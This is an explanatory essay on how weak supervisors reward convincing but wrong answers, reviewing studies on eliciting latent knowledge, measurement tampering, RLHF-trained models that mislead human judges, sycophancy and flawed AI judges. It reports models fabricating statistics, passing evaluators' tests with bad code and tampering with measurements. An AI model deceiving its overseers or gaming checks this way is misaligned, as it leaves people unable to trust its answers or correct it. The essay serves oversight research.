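A weak supervisor, such as a person or a less capable model, can judge an answer only by what it can see in it. Suppose the supervisor labels each answer "good" if it looks good, while the true label depends on whether it is good. The two labels differ on a small share ε of answers. For simplicity, assume that all of these answers look good but are not, such as a program that passes the obvious tests but fails on unusual input.

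Answers that look good but are not form the minority group, and appearance is the spurious feature. The supervisor judges every majority answer correctly and every minority answer incorrectly, which is the most extreme form of group-dependent error.

### Two rules for the same labels

A strong student could learn to predict either appearance or truth:

| | Student that predicts appearance | Student that predicts truth |
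|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the weak labels | 100% | 1 − ε |
| Accuracy on the majority | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the minority | 0% | 100% |

When ε is above zero, detecting appearance therefore gives a lower loss than detecting truth, though perhaps not by much. Suppose half of the answers are good and ε is 1%. A student that detects only truth can reduce its average cross-entropy loss from 0.69, the loss from guessing, to about 0.05, while one that detects appearance can reduce it to zero. Detecting truth gives about 93% of the possible improvement, so a student that finds truth easier to detect may learn it first and copy the supervisor's mistakes only with longer training.

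If ε is zero in the training data, a rule based on truth and a rule based on appearance both fit every label, however much data there is, just as the bird and the background both predict the labels of majority images. Filtering out every convincing wrong answer therefore removes the student's reason to prefer appearance, but does not teach it to prefer truth.

A small ε can also produce a large error rate among the answers a developer keeps. Suppose the developer keeps only the answers that the supervisor approves, and the supervisor approves every good answer plus some wrong ones that make up 2% of all answers. On an easy task where 78% of answers are good, 2 of every 80 approved answers are wrong, or 2.5%. On a hard task where only 6% are good, 2 of every 8 approved answers are wrong, or 25%.

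### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the same ambiguity with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it. To predict that video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somehow. The researchers therefore want to train an added part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

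People can give reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers. The "direct translator" reports what the system represents about the diamond. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. The two have identical loss if people make no mistakes in the training data, but any mistake makes training favor the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

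This argument shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. Experiments are needed to find out which rule real models tend to learn.

### When something else is easier to detect than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting true answers from a language model without true labels for the task. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods were of three main kinds:

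- **Prompting.** The model judges a claim directly, or after seeing examples labeled with its own earlier answers.
- **Unsupervised probes.** A probe is a linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers added "true" and then "false" to each claim and compared the activations. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Another, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction in which the differences vary most.
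- **Easy-to-hard probes.** These learn from true labels on a much easier task, which here was judging statements that one number is larger than another.

In the first test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. The researchers added a cue unrelated to which solution was right. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense lowered it by less than 2.

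Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it was the most salient cue to the model. This explanation is relevant when ε is zero, because no label then rewarded the methods for using the cue.

The second test used LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In a set of online comments, most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

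The third test comes closer to having a rare minority. The researchers collected 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands from AI agents, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. They trained each method on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence gets a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

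When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model. The proportion of safe sequences could not affect this probe because it learned only from the number comparisons. With the smaller model, the probe scored 0.67, although other methods could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

These scores may be somewhat too high. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could do better than chance by detecting who wrote the commands. The researchers also used the true labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

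Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any other method that fine-tunes the model. They point out that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to those of the unsupervised techniques, so a salient cue would plausibly mislead a student too, but nobody has shown this on these data sets.

### Measurement tampering

Canavan and colleagues used cues unrelated to the truth. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four data sets in which some of the available labels are wrong, as when ε is above zero. Each input comes with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In a "trusted" set, the cases are simple and the measurements always match the truth. In a larger "untrusted" set, the measurements are sometimes all positive although the outcome did not occur. The researchers call these fake positives.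 The table gives the share of fake positives among untrusted training examples whose measurements are all positive, calculated from the published proportions.

| Data set | What the label should say | Measurements | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a list after a short program runs | Three checks that the program can falsify | 20% |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really makes its target profit | Three audits that it may deceive | 45% |
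| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 9% |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Five to ten test cases | 11% |

The detection methods could use the inputs and the measurements, but no true labels from the untrusted set. Roger and colleagues scored them by how often they ranked a real positive above a fake one. On the diamond data, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on true labels. On the stories, the best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect. It also helped on the text data. On the programs, no technique beat the baselines.

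The best technique on the stories and texts relied on contradictions between measurements. If one audit finds the profit and another does not, somebody may have tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The researchers trained a probe to recognize such examples, then looked for signs of tampering where all measurements agreed. The technique needs several different checks on each answer, so it does not work with a supervisor that gives only a single verdict.

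The results probably overstate how well detection would work against a capable system, because Roger and colleagues created the fake positives in advance and did not train any system to avoid detection. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger ones might represent the truth more clearly.

### Answers that win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The reward for answers came from models that imitated human judgments. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

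People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved | Judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
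| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved. The third column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows a change in how convincing the wrong answers were. The trained models invented statistics to support wrong answers and wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. A probe that had detected planted bad behavior almost perfectly did little better than chance on these models.

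However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have determined the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

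Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell while the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common in training software, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long documents.

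The two sets of results are compatible. A judge who cannot see the evidence can reward only an answer's appearance, so training improves appearance. If the judge can see the evidence, a correct answer is often the easiest way to get approval. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about judges who cannot check answers than about RLHF in general.

More recent work suggests that AI judges have a similar weakness. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a judge that reasoned step by step with the answer in front of it still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. The researchers also had the judge solve the task before comparing answers, but this defense was limited by the judge's own ability. When the judge's solution was wrong, selecting for high scores reproduced its mistake, and the scores looked excellent throughout.

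Such judges also tend to make the kind of error assumed here, endorsing wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that AI critics wrongly endorsed 7–20% of the answers they reviewed. They raised false objections to only 0.8–1.7% of answers to science questions and 3.0–10.7% of answers to programming problems. Wrong endorsements were more common than false objections for every pair of models, though only narrowly for the weakest pair.

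An answer can be wrong because the model followed a misleading cue or because it lacks the ability to find the right answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) separates these causes by defining sycophancy as agreement with a false belief signaled in the prompt, which excludes errors that occur without the signal. Researchers could test a student the same way, by asking each question with and without the misleading cue.

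### Training on easy cases with reliable labels

One possible reply is to avoid the wrong labels by training only on cases that people can judge correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well this works with

supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three scores are on hard test questions, for a model trained on easy data, one trained on hard data and one with no training on the task. This differs from the gap recovered in weak-to-strong studies, which is measured from the supervisor's score.

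The result was usually between 70% and 100% for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Hase and colleagues defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Easy data could be the better choice when hard data had noisier labels or cost more to collect. The benefit may decline when the difference in difficulty is very large.

These experiments show that easy labels can bring out knowledge a model already has. The researchers did not separately measure accuracy on answers that look good but are wrong, so the experiments do not show that the model will use its knowledge in those cases. If appearance and truth always agree in the easy data, ε is zero, and judging by appearance and judging by truth both fit the data.

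Adding easy examples of deception does not necessarily help. In the vault example, people recognize obvious tampering, so a human simulator also gives the right answer in those cases. To distinguish a human simulator from a model that reports the truth, developers need cases that would fool the supervisor but whose true answer they know.

The method failed in several of the tests above. On LIAR, the easy-to-hard probe followed political leaning, as almost every other method did. On the generated stories, probes trained on the trusted examples ranked fake positives above real ones more often than not. The probes had apparently learned a feature from the easy labels that predicted the wrong answer on the harder cases.

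### Combining several predictors

An ensemble might find the truth even if the most salient feature is something else. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by how well it did on the easy task or by whether it agreed with the rest. Ensembles of PCA probes did better than the other methods on LIAR, but no ensemble was reliable across all tests.

An ensemble needs at least one member that tracks the truth and a way to give that member enough weight. Weighting probes by how much they agree could fail if most of them follow the misleading cue. Weighting them by their performance on the easy task works only if the best probe on that task is also good on the hard task, which brings back the problem of easy-to-hard training.

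### Describing the supervisor's weakness

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed feedback but describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then describe an ideal evaluator when they use the model. In one test, a model had to say whether a user's one-digit sum was correct, and the reward for agreeing with a wrong sum varied with how suggestible the evaluator was. The method reduced approval of wrong sums from 47.9% to 21.6%, but the original sycophancy persisted in three of the nine training runs.

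The test was also easier than the case of convincing wrong answers. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting it, so truthful answers received the higher reward whenever the evaluator was not very suggestible. With convincing wrong answers, truthful answers never receive the higher reward on the minority group. The method also requires developers to know how easily the supervisor can be fooled on each example.

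In a second test, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles. With correct descriptions of the slant, it was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without them. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions made up for only part of the drop.

### A few trusted labels in the rare group

The most direct way to address the problem is to get true labels for some of the convincing wrong answers. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 10,000 answers, of which half are good and 1% (ε) look good but are not. The supervisor then approves 5,100 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Experts who check approved answers at random need about 510 checks to find 10 of the wrong ones. Comparing the supervisor with a student that has learned to judge by appearance would not shorten the search, because the two never disagree.

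Correcting 10 of the 100 wrong labels is not enough by itself to favor the truthful rule. The appearance rule would contradict only the 10 corrected labels, while the truthful rule would contradict the 90 that are still wrong, so each corrected label would need more than nine times the weight of an ordinary one. If developers could remove those 90 wrong labels, the 10 corrected ones would favor the truthful rule without extra weight.

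*Trust Functions* uses the supervisor's activations to filter out wrong labels. On tests of general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the remaining labels matched and sometimes outperformed students trained on true labels. But the method may not work on convincing wrong answers, because it needs the supervisor's activations to differ when the supervisor accepts a wrong answer. It also cannot be used when the supervisor is a person.

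Roger and colleagues point out that developers cannot give extra weight to tampered examples if they do not know of any. Experts with more time or better tools can find some, but these are probably the less convincing ones. A student could also memorize the corrected examples and judge the rest by appearance.

Some trusted examples are therefore more useful for testing than for training. A student that judges answers only by appearance would fail all of them, so even five would distinguish it from a truthful one. With 20 examples, the standard error for a student that is right half the time is about 11 percentage points. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the student can catch wrong answers convincing enough to fool the experts.
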